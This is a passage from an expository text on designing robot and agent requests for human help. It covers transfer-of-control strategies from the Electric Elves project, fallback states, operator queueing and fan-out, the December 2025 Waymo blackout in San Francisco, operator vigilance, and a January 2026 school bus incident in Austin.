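The first version learned from examples using C4.5, a program that builds decision trees (branching series of tests). Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation. It also asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. C4.5 built one tree to choose the action and another to determine when to ask. If the second tree's result was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, and people wasted time in meeting rooms.

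The researchers then had Friday carry out the first tree's action if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This worked better until the system ran around the clock, when it made some serious mistakes.

| What a Friday did | Why |
|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It over-generalised from its training examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit ran out and forced a choice |
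| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to others |
| Volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give | The time limit ran out, and it had over-generalised from a few examples |

A time limit helps only if the agent's own decision is acceptable when the limit runs out. Friday had little more information after five minutes of silence than before. It also used the same limit wherever the user was. Users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, as the researchers assumed, 63% of replies from the desk arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of those from the handheld device do.

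### A planned sequence of transfers

The researchers replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence planned in advance that specifies who may decide, for how long, and what the agent does to gain time if nobody has decided. Under the strategy written H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide before the agent does. D stands for a change to the arrangements, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. Under H(5)DH(15)A, the agent gives the human five minutes, postpones the meeting, gives the human another 15 minutes, and then decides. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control decides.

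To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here, P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, so it describes how quickly people reply. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, which combines the chance of a mistake with its cost. W(t) is the total cost of having waited until t. For a strategy that asks the user and has the agent decide at time T, the formula has two parts:

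EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

Postponing changes the cost of waiting. If the agent gains d minutes at time S, for a price of k, the total cost of waiting until a later time t becomes

W(S) + [W(t − d) − W(S − d)] + k

The first term is the cost already incurred. The bracket is the cost since the postponement, calculated as if the clock had been set back d minutes.

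### Three plans for one question

Suppose the last order for a lorry is for "the blue bottle", and the bin holds two blue bottles. The right bottle is worth 100 minutes of work, and the wrong one is worth nothing. The operator always knows which is right, but the robot would be guessing, so its decision is worth 50 minutes on average.

The lorry is due to leave in ten minutes. Holding it for the bottle does little harm at first, but later makes other deliveries late. The total penalty is 20 by minute 20, 60 by minute 30, 140 by minute 40 and 300 from minute 50. The dispatcher can postpone the departure once, by 20 minutes, for a penalty of 20. For simplicity, an answer counts as arriving at the end of a ten-minute period, and the operator's time carries no penalty.

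If the operator has a 50% chance of answering in each period, asking and waiting is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.125 × 40 + 0.0625 × (−40) + 0.0625 × (−200) = 60

The next table gives the value of each plan when the operator is hard to reach, fairly busy, or at the screen.

| Plan | 10% chance of an answer per period | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
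| Ask and wait | −113.7 | 60.0 | 97.5 |
| Ask, then guess after 10 minutes | 55.0 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Ask, then guess after 20 minutes | 41.5 | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| Ask, postpone after 10 minutes, ask again, guess after 40 minutes | 34.6 | 84.4 | 98.0 |

When the operator is at the screen, all plans that involve asking work about equally well. When the operator is hard to reach, asking and waiting is disastrous, and the best plan is to give up after ten minutes. Postponing helps most when the operator is fairly busy. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. Extra time is unnecessary if the user answers quickly, and if the user hardly ever answers, getting extra time does some harm and brings no benefit.

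Their analysis also shows that an agent should take a decision back only when the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. Suppose that every minute of holding the lorry lost two minutes of work, and that the expected wait for a reply was always ten more minutes. The expected loss would then be 20 minutes of work, less than the advantage of 50, so the robot should keep waiting however long it had already waited. A time limit makes sense when the loss from waiting accelerates, when the person becomes less likely to reply, or when the robot's own decision improves.

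### How a Markov decision process selects the strategy

If a user leaves the office in the middle of a strategy, they become harder to reach, and the best next step may change. The researchers therefore had Friday choose each step with a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, the actions possible in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

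For a meeting, the state included who had control, whether the user had replied, the time relative to the meeting and the user's location. Friday could ask, wait, delay the meeting, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. The reward combined the quality of the decision and the value of the meeting, minus penalties for contacting the user, keeping people waiting and rescheduling.

A standard algorithm called value iteration then finds the best action in every state, which is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the states that may follow. In the bottle example, suppose the fairly busy operator hasn't answered after ten minutes. Guessing now is worth 50. Waiting another ten minutes and then guessing is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. Postponing and asking again is worth 68.8, so the robot postpones.

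The model used 2,800 states for each meeting, mainly because it divided time finely. The penalty for rescheduling a meeting grew each time and became infinite at the fourth delay, so Friday could no longer delay a meeting 50 times. Users could also forbid certain states or actions. Some prevented Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting.

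### What happened in daily use

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half their meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. After the new version took over, none of the four serious mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

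This is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The four mistakes are only examples, so they don't give an error rate for the first version. The researchers were also among the users, and they set the costs themselves. When they varied the costs, small changes around the chosen values barely altered Friday's behaviour, but small changes elsewhere in the range could alter it a great deal.

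Some people also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on the project, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) count privacy and office social norms among the main lessons.

A designer may not need a method as complex as a Markov decision process. Friday also ran auctions to choose who would give the group's research talks, and had to decide when to stop waiting for bids. Conditions varied little from one auction to the next, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the team leader and then decided. When they replayed three auctions, which had lasted days, the two versions closed them within a few hours of each other.

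To see whether longer strategies were useful outside their office, Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. The best plan was usually to hand over the decision and leave it there when waiting did little harm, and to ask briefly and then act when the harm grew fast. Longer sequences were most useful between these extremes. In all the simulations, the harm from waiting grew exponentially, which favours taking decisions back, so the 70% doesn't carry over to jobs where the harm builds at a steady rate.

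Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, later applied such strategies to many drones and a few people. A small program carried each open coordination decision around the team and either got a person's input or made the decision itself.

### When stopping is safe

The last step of a strategy can be a fallback state, which is often safer than the robot's best guess. If a Friday had postponed the weekly meeting instead of cancelling it, its user could have corrected the mistake. A good fallback state is easy to reverse and doesn't get worse while the robot waits.

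Stopping on the spot is the simplest fallback, but it isn't always harmless.

| Where the robot is when time runs out | What happens if it stops there | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Beside a bin, with nothing in its gripper | The order may be late | Set the bin aside and continue |
| Holding a vase with suction | The vase falls if the vacuum fails | Lower it onto a shelf, then stop |
| In front of a fire door | It blocks the way out | Drive to a parking bay |
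| Halfway through pouring detergent | The container overflows | Turn the bottle upright, then stop |
| Carrying frozen food | The food thaws | Return it to the freezer |

Most of the better fallbacks take time and need a working robot, so the time limit on a request must leave the robot enough time to reach its fallback state. If a drone has 15 minutes of battery left and needs four minutes to fly back and land, plus a three-minute reserve, it can wait at most eight minutes for an answer. If it hovers for the full 15 minutes, it will have no power left to land safely.

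The fallback must also work under the conditions that prevented an answer. A robot that has lost its network connection can't ask someone to fetch it, so it must be able to park without help. Ordinary control software should carry out the fallback, because the vision-language-action models Jang and colleagues tested often kept moving when they had no valid instruction.

A fallback that is safe for one robot can be harmful when many use it at once. One robotaxi waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but during a blackout in San Francisco, stopped robotaxis added to the traffic jams. In the warehouse, one parking bay is enough if robots rarely need it, but not if a network failure sends all 20 there together.

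The fallback can also be another person. *Calendar.help* (2017) describes a scheduling assistant that split common requests into small tasks, automated those it could and gave the rest to people. Unusual requests went to a trained human assistant. Passing a decision to a second person helps if the first lacks the skill or is away, but the second person's answer needs a time limit too.

### Taking a decision back

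The operator may be about to press a button when the time limit runs out. If the robot starts moving at that moment, both may act as if the decision is theirs. The software should therefore keep a single record of who has the decision and change it in one step. It should treat any answer that arrives after that change as late.

The robot should then withdraw the question from the operator's screen, show what it is going to do instead, and look at the scene again before acting. The picture it sent with the question may be 20 minutes old, and another robot may have emptied the bin.

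A slow or missing answer is easier to handle if the robot never gave up its authority to act. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* discusses robots of this kind, which follow a human leader's commands but can still act on their own judgement. A warehouse robot that only asked a question can continue without the answer. If a person was steering, the robot can't end the handover as easily. A person who has to take over from the robot needs time to understand the situation before they can steer safely.

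### Answers that arrive late

Late answers are common. Waymo says its cars usually resolve the situation before the remote assistant replies. Any robot that acts before its question is answered needs a rule for handling answers that arrive late.

How long an answer stays valid depends on what it is about, so its age alone doesn't show whether it still holds. "The customer wants the tall bottle" may hold for days, while "the aisle is clear" may be wrong after two seconds. Each request should therefore include an identifying number, the time it was sent and the facts the answer depends on. For a question about wrapped boxes, those facts might be the picture of the bin and a note that nobody has touched the bin since. When the answer arrives, the software checks whether the request is still open and whether the facts still hold.

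The form of the answer also matters. If the operator replies "the box on the left" and another robot has meanwhile removed that box, the reply now refers to a different one. If the operator instead clicks on the box in the picture and the robot tracks it, the software can detect that the box has gone.

Sometimes a late answer shows that the robot has already made the wrong choice. If the small bottle is still on the loading dock, the robot can swap it for the tall one. If the lorry has left, the operator can warn the customer. Either way, the answer is a useful training label, provided the record shows that it came after the robot acted.

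The choice of strategy depends on an estimate of how quickly people reply, and late and missing answers affect that estimate too. Suppose the robots send the fairly busy operator 100 questions and withdraw each one after 20 minutes. About 50 answers arrive in the first ten minutes, 25 arrive in the next ten, and 25 never arrive. A designer who counts only the answered questions would see that 50 of 75 replies came within ten minutes and estimate a 67% chance of an answer per ten-minute period. The correct estimate is 50%, which is the 75 answers divided by the 150 periods in which a question was open. The error is larger when people are harder to reach. If the true chance were 10% per period, the designer would estimate 53% by the same method, and the robots would keep holding the lorry for an operator who is unlikely to answer.

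## Matching the number of requests to the people available

People take longer to reply when more robots send them requests. An operator might answer a question at once on a quiet shift but take ten minutes to reach it on a busy one. The designer therefore needs to know how many robots one person can look after and how long a request will wait as the load grows.

### Fan-out

The usual first estimate is fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after at an acceptable level of performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend to bring the robot back to peak performance.

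Suppose a robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those ten minutes, the operator has time to help 20 other robots for 30 seconds each. Counting the robot the operator started with, the total is 21:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, get the same result by dividing 1 by the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Here that share is 0.5 minutes out of every 10.5, or about 4.8%, which gives 21 robots per person.

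Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to 41. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times affect each other. A robot that accepts very detailed instructions may work alone for longer, but writing them may take up all the time saved. Slowing a robot down also increases its neglect time, but usually doesn't get more work done.

When robots are of different kinds, Crandall and colleagues also test whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. For example, a cleaning robot might work for an hour and then need five minutes of help, while a picking robot works for two minutes and then needs 30 seconds. Together they take up only 28% of the operator's time. But the picking robot can't work alone for the five minutes the operator spends helping the cleaning robot, so the team fails the test.

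Measured values depend heavily on the task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could, so each robot took up 60% of a person's time without planning and 43% with it. When Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood had people assign goals to simulated search robots, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

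Researchers still use fan-out to choose team sizes. In pilot tests for *FleetScape* (2026), each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover lasted about 38 seconds, including five to get oriented. The researchers used times like these to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for their main study.

### Why waiting lowers the number

A fan-out of 21 assumes that the robots need help one after another, each just as the operator becomes free. If two ask at once, one of them waits. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell proposed a correction that adds waiting time to interaction time:

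fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits an average of 30 seconds, the fan-out falls from 21 to 11. But waiting time depends on the number of robots, so a designer can't measure it with one robot and use that value in the formula.

Queueing theory can be used to calculate both together. In the next table, the averages are still ten minutes and 30 seconds, but individual times vary randomly. Each robot stops while it waits.

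| Robots | Mean wait | Robots working at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 seconds | 9.2 |
| 15 | 42 seconds | 13.4 |
| 21 | 1.6 minutes | 17.4 |
| 30 | 4.6 minutes | 19.8 |

Going from 21 robots to 30 adds little more than two working robots, because the others are waiting. Olsen and Goodrich describe the same levelling off and suggest measuring fan-out by adding robots until performance stops improving. They also say the real limit may be lower than the calculated one, because robots can get in each other's way, and a person with more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes longer.

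Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that false alarms also lower the limit, and that the standard formula ignores them. If needless requests made the robots in the example ask every five minutes instead of every ten, the fan-out would fall to 11.

Letting robots wait for help may be worthwhile if it saves the person time. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they pushed objects aside to reach a target. Twenty scenes would take at most 25 minutes of the person's time this way, compared with 100 minutes one at a time. The system waited 15 seconds on average for the person's input, and the robots succeeded slightly less often.

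### Why a queue worsens suddenly

Because the warehouse robots carry on working while they wait for an answer, a long queue does nothing to slow the arrival of new questions. If questions arrive at random and the answer times vary randomly too, the average wait before the operator starts on a question is

wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

where λ is the number of questions that arrive in an hour and μ is the number the operator can answer, which is 120.

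| Questions per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Mean wait | Questions waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds | 0.5 |
| 80 | 67% | 1 minute | 1.3 |
| 100 | 83% | 2.5 minutes | 4 |
| 110 | 92% | 5.5 minutes | 10 |
| 116 | 97% | 14.5 minutes | 28 |
| 119 | 99% | 59.5 minutes | 118 |

The two detectors described earlier, with false-alarm rates of 5% and 8%, produce the loads of 80 and 116 questions. Raising the rate from 5% to 8% makes the average wait more than 14 times as long.

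The wait rises so steeply because the operator can't answer questions before they arrive, so idle time in the morning doesn't help when 12 questions arrive together in the afternoon. At 80 questions an hour, the operator has spare capacity for 40 more and clears those 12 in about 18 minutes. At 116 an hour, the operator has spare capacity for only four more and takes three hours to clear the backlog, and another burst will probably arrive in that time.

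Near the limit, the calculation is also very sensitive to its inputs. The unrounded load from the less accurate detector is 115.7 questions an hour, which gives a wait of 13.4 minutes instead of 14.5. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the wait would be half as long. A queue that starts empty each morning might not reach the averages in the bottom rows within one shift. The table can therefore help a designer decide which loads to avoid, but it can't predict the wait to the minute.

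At 116 questions an hour, adding a second operator cuts the average wait from 14.5 minutes to about nine seconds if both take questions from a single queue. If each operator instead answered only the questions from their own ten robots, the average wait would be about 28 seconds, because one operator could be idle while questions waited for the other.

### Ranking, batching and raising the threshold

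Ranking requests by urgency lets the operator always take urgent ones next. At 116 questions an hour, if a fifth are urgent, the urgent ones wait 36 seconds on average, and the others wait 18 minutes instead of 14.5. The overall average wait stays the same because the operator doesn't answer any faster.

A low-ranked request may never reach the front of the queue, so its rank should rise as it waits. A late order for socks, for example, may matter little at ten o'clock but a great deal five minutes before the lorry leaves. The ranking also depends on the robots' own estimates, so a robot that badly underestimates how much trouble it is in will send its question to the back.

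Batching groups similar questions so the operator has to get oriented only once. If the first picture of wrapped boxes takes 30 seconds and each further picture takes ten, a set of ten takes two minutes instead of five. But the first question has to wait for the set to fill, which takes nearly seven minutes if 80 such questions arrive each hour. The operator can also repeat a misunderstanding across the whole set, for example by mistaking a fold in the wrapping for the gap between two boxes and giving the same wrong answer ten times.

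Raising the threshold reduces the number of questions, and the cost rule supports this up to a point, because asking takes longer when the queue is long. For a jar of sauce, the threshold rises from 4% to 12% when asking takes ten minutes instead of two.

However, the queue often grows because conditions have become unfamiliar, which is when the robot's estimates are least reliable. Suppose the robot estimates a 5% risk for a jar in the new shrink-wrap, and the true risk is 30%. It would have asked under the old threshold, but now it lifts the jar, for an expected loss of 30 minutes, compared with 12 for asking even with the long queue. Raising the threshold only for cheap items with well-tested estimates, and leaving the rest in a fallback state, is safer. As with handing back control, the threshold should come down again only when the queue is much shorter than it was when the threshold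 went up.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction until someone replies.

The following times come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

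| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
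| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and starts parking or recalling its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post about the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the delays to a backlog created by a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. A few assistants could handle the checks when there were few cars, but the same rule caused overload once the fleet had grown.

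Accounts of the blackout often confuse stops with vehicles. A report by the county transportation authority (SFCTA) on a March 2026 hearing describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo's filing lists 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, so some cars stopped more than once. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and some may have been due to ordinary congestion. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, people had to retrieve the vehicle.

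Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty in the first hours, but the head of the city's emergency department said at the hearing that problems started almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline between about 3 pm and 8 pm, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Both accounts can be partly right, since a fleet can cope well on average while a single car blocks a fire engine. But the city's records suggest there were warning signs well before the number of requests surged at five o'clock.

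The hotline was overloaded along with the system handling the cars' requests. People trying to report a stalled car had to wait, which delayed information that could have helped Waymo decide which car to move first.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having problems. That would have stopped new trips from adding to the requests, although cars already carrying passengers would still have had to cross dark junctions.

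### How one cause makes many robots ask at once

The queueing table assumes that robots make requests independently, which makes the demand from a large fleet quite predictable. If 800 cars each ask one 30-second question an hour at random moments, about seven questions are open at any time, and the number exceeds 15 less than 0.2% of the time. But if a blackout makes one car in ten ask for help, 80 questions arrive within the same minute. Staffing based on the average rate could then be far too low, even if that rate had been measured perfectly for years.

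*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates, from tests with one robot on four tasks, that ten robots learning together would occupy a shared operator between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The paper notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait. If a single cause stopped all ten robots, nine would still have to wait for the operator.

Stalled cars can also create further requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who helps the car at the back achieves nothing until the one in front has moved, so requests have to be ranked by their effect on the whole street. Smith speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have caused longer delays than a staff shortage alone would have.

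When many robots have the same question, it makes sense to answer it once. For the delivery in unfamiliar shrink-wrap, an operator could tell all 20 robots how to recognise two boxes wrapped together, instead of answering 168 questions an hour. Waymo has since done something similar for power cuts. According to its filing, a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars in such a region don't need to ask about dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

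If a shared answer is wrong for one kind of junction, every car in the region may make the same error there. Shared answers also work only for causes that someone has anticipated. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes how Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked traffic on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 am. Running fewer cars limits the number that can get stuck, whether or not an assistant could help them.

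### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's figures from February 2026 show about 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles. About half of the assistants were in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rate of requests isn't public, but these figures are enough to calculate how often the cars could request help before the assistants fell behind.

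If an answer takes 30 seconds, which is an assumption, each assistant can give 120 an hour and all 70 can give 8,400. Divided among 3,000 vehicles, this is

8,400 / 3,000 = 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour

or one request every 21 minutes. With answers that take a minute, the break-even rate would be 1.4. The real limit per car on the road is higher than 2.8, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are always charging or parked. On the other hand, the 70 include the team that handles collisions and emergency services, whose members may be unavailable for ordinary questions.

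Waymo's distance figures avoid the problem of parked cars. Each week, its vehicles were driving over four million miles and providing over 400,000 rides. Seventy people answering around the clock could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or roughly one for every three miles and 3.5 for every ride. The normal rate of requests is probably well below this, since Waymo says replies usually come promptly.

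A large team can also work much closer to its limit than a single operator can. If one person is busy 95% of the time, a question that takes 30 seconds to answer waits 9.5 minutes on average. If 70 people share one queue and are equally busy, the same question waits about five seconds, because someone is nearly always about to finish. This holds for random bursts of requests, but not when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason.

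If every crossing of the 7,000 dark signals in December had required a 30-second answer, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for each of 70 people. This rough estimate assumes the same staffing as in February and leaves out repeated requests, other cities and crossings that needed longer attention. Still, the day's total was probably manageable. The assistants were more likely overwhelmed by the timing of the requests, how the system assigned them, or how long each one took. Adding permanent staff in proportion to the average load would therefore be an expensive way to prevent a repeat.

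The Voice of San Francisco reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more people during an emergency. The extra people would help only if they could start work within minutes. Until they start, the cars need a safe place to wait, and the company needs a rule for when to stop sending out more cars.

The fleet has also grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a November 2026 recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. With 70 assistants on duty, the break-even rate would now be about 1.9 requests per vehicle per hour. Keeping it at 2.8 would take about 105 assistants.

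## Keeping the person's judgement reliable

With enough staff, every request gets an answer in time, but the answer can still be wrong. The cost rule uses a fixed error rate for the operator, but that rate partly depends on what the robots send. People overlook problems that rarely occur, and they take a system less seriously if most of its warnings are false.

### Why people miss rare problems

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when a tenth of the images or fewer contain one.

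This matters more as robots improve. Once the warehouse robots' failure rate falls to 0.5%, only about five of their 65 hourly requests involve a pick that would fail. An operator who missed 30% of those would let one or two bad picks through each hour, yet could still be right about more than 97% of the requests.

Psychologists explain such errors with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell a problem from a harmless case, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they report a problem. Sensitivity is usually calculated as

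d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. An operator with a d′ of 2.5 could miss 7% of problems and wrongly refuse 15% of harmless picks. With a stricter criterion, the same operator would miss 30% and wrongly refuse only 2.4%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and explain that rarity mainly makes people's criterion stricter, so they need more evidence before reporting a target. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects and deciding sooner that nothing is there.

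The stricter criterion can be rational. With 65 requests an hour, it produces about three errors, compared with nine or ten for the more lenient one. But more of those errors are missed problems, which is acceptable for socks but not for vases. A sharper camera may improve an operator's sensitivity without making the criterion more lenient.

### Losing attention and skill

Attention also declines over time. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that this vigilance decrement usually begins within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of the decline occurring in the first 15 minutes.

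Feedback can reduce the vigilance decrement. In one experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did 900 trials in 18 minutes, with or without periodic feedback. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. These are standard deviations of the change across people.

Feedback doesn't always help. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which telling people after each answer whether they were right made them more likely to miss rare targets, probably because the feedback confirmed how rare the targets were. A warehouse operator who sees "correct" after each of 60 approvals in a row may learn mainly that approving is safe.

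Vigilance doesn't always decline over time. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to hold back a response to certain signals. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of trials under high task demands, but stayed at about 65% under low demands. Researchers also disagree about the cause of the decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the view that much of it comes from people requiring stronger evidence before they report a target, as they also do when targets are rare. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the share of targets detected isn't enough to tell whether people have adopted this stricter criterion or become less able to distinguish targets from other signals.

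Vigilance experiments are more like watching robots all day than answering occasional requests. The feedback experiment had 50 trials a minute, while the idle warehouse operator gets 12 questions an hour. That operator's attention could still drift, but the timings from these experiments may not apply to it.

Operators can also lose their skills gradually through lack of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest situations while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Operators who only take over in emergencies therefore need some routine manual work or practice in a simulator.

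In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency, the tendency to check a usually reliable system too little. They concluded that it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. A second job may therefore relieve an idle operator's boredom but make their checking worse.

### What false alarms do

Designers often set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation to miss as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting cry-wolf phenomenon, in which frequent false alarms reduce people's trust, so they respond more slowly or less often.

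Even one false alarm may slow a person's response to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers received warnings to make way for emergency vehicles on three occasions. Those whose first two warnings were true moved over faster on the third than those who had received a false one. Whether drivers had received one false alarm or two made no measurable difference.

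Other experiments haven't found a simple relationship between how reliable warnings are and how people respond to them. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings of road hazards whether the warnings were highly reliable or not. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. It also cites one in which false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

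Unlike a driver, who can ignore a warning and keep driving, a warehouse operator has to answer a request to clear it, so distrust is more likely to make the operator approve it without looking. A detector that raises many false alarms also makes real problems rare among the requests.

An operator who checks every request carefully can still have a high approval rate. If 92% of the picks that robots ask about are harmless, a careful operator will approve about 92% of them, while one who approves everything will approve 100%. The designer has to find out how each operator responds to picks that should be rejected.

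### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a traffic violation in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 that followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, and Texas law required traffic to wait. Three other vehicles passed the bus anyway. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same, but there were no crashes.

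The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its account doesn't specify what the assistant could see, how long they looked, or what probability the car's software assigned to the signals being on. The case therefore can't be counted as an example of inattention or habitual approval. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the question, but this is uncertain because the NTSB gives only the order of events.

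*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report from Senator Markey's investigation, asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the case isn't evidence about Waymo's overseas staff. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. That would hardly matter for a stationary bus, though the delay in this case could have been longer.

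The car's software had caused similar violations before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on. Waymo had installed a fix in all affected cars by 17 November 2025, two months before the assistant's wrong answer. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, and that it is now investigating their causes. The investigation may show whether wrong answers from assistants contributed to other cases.

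Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, but a scheme that asks a person for help should be able to prevent that error instead of repeating it.

### What the question should show

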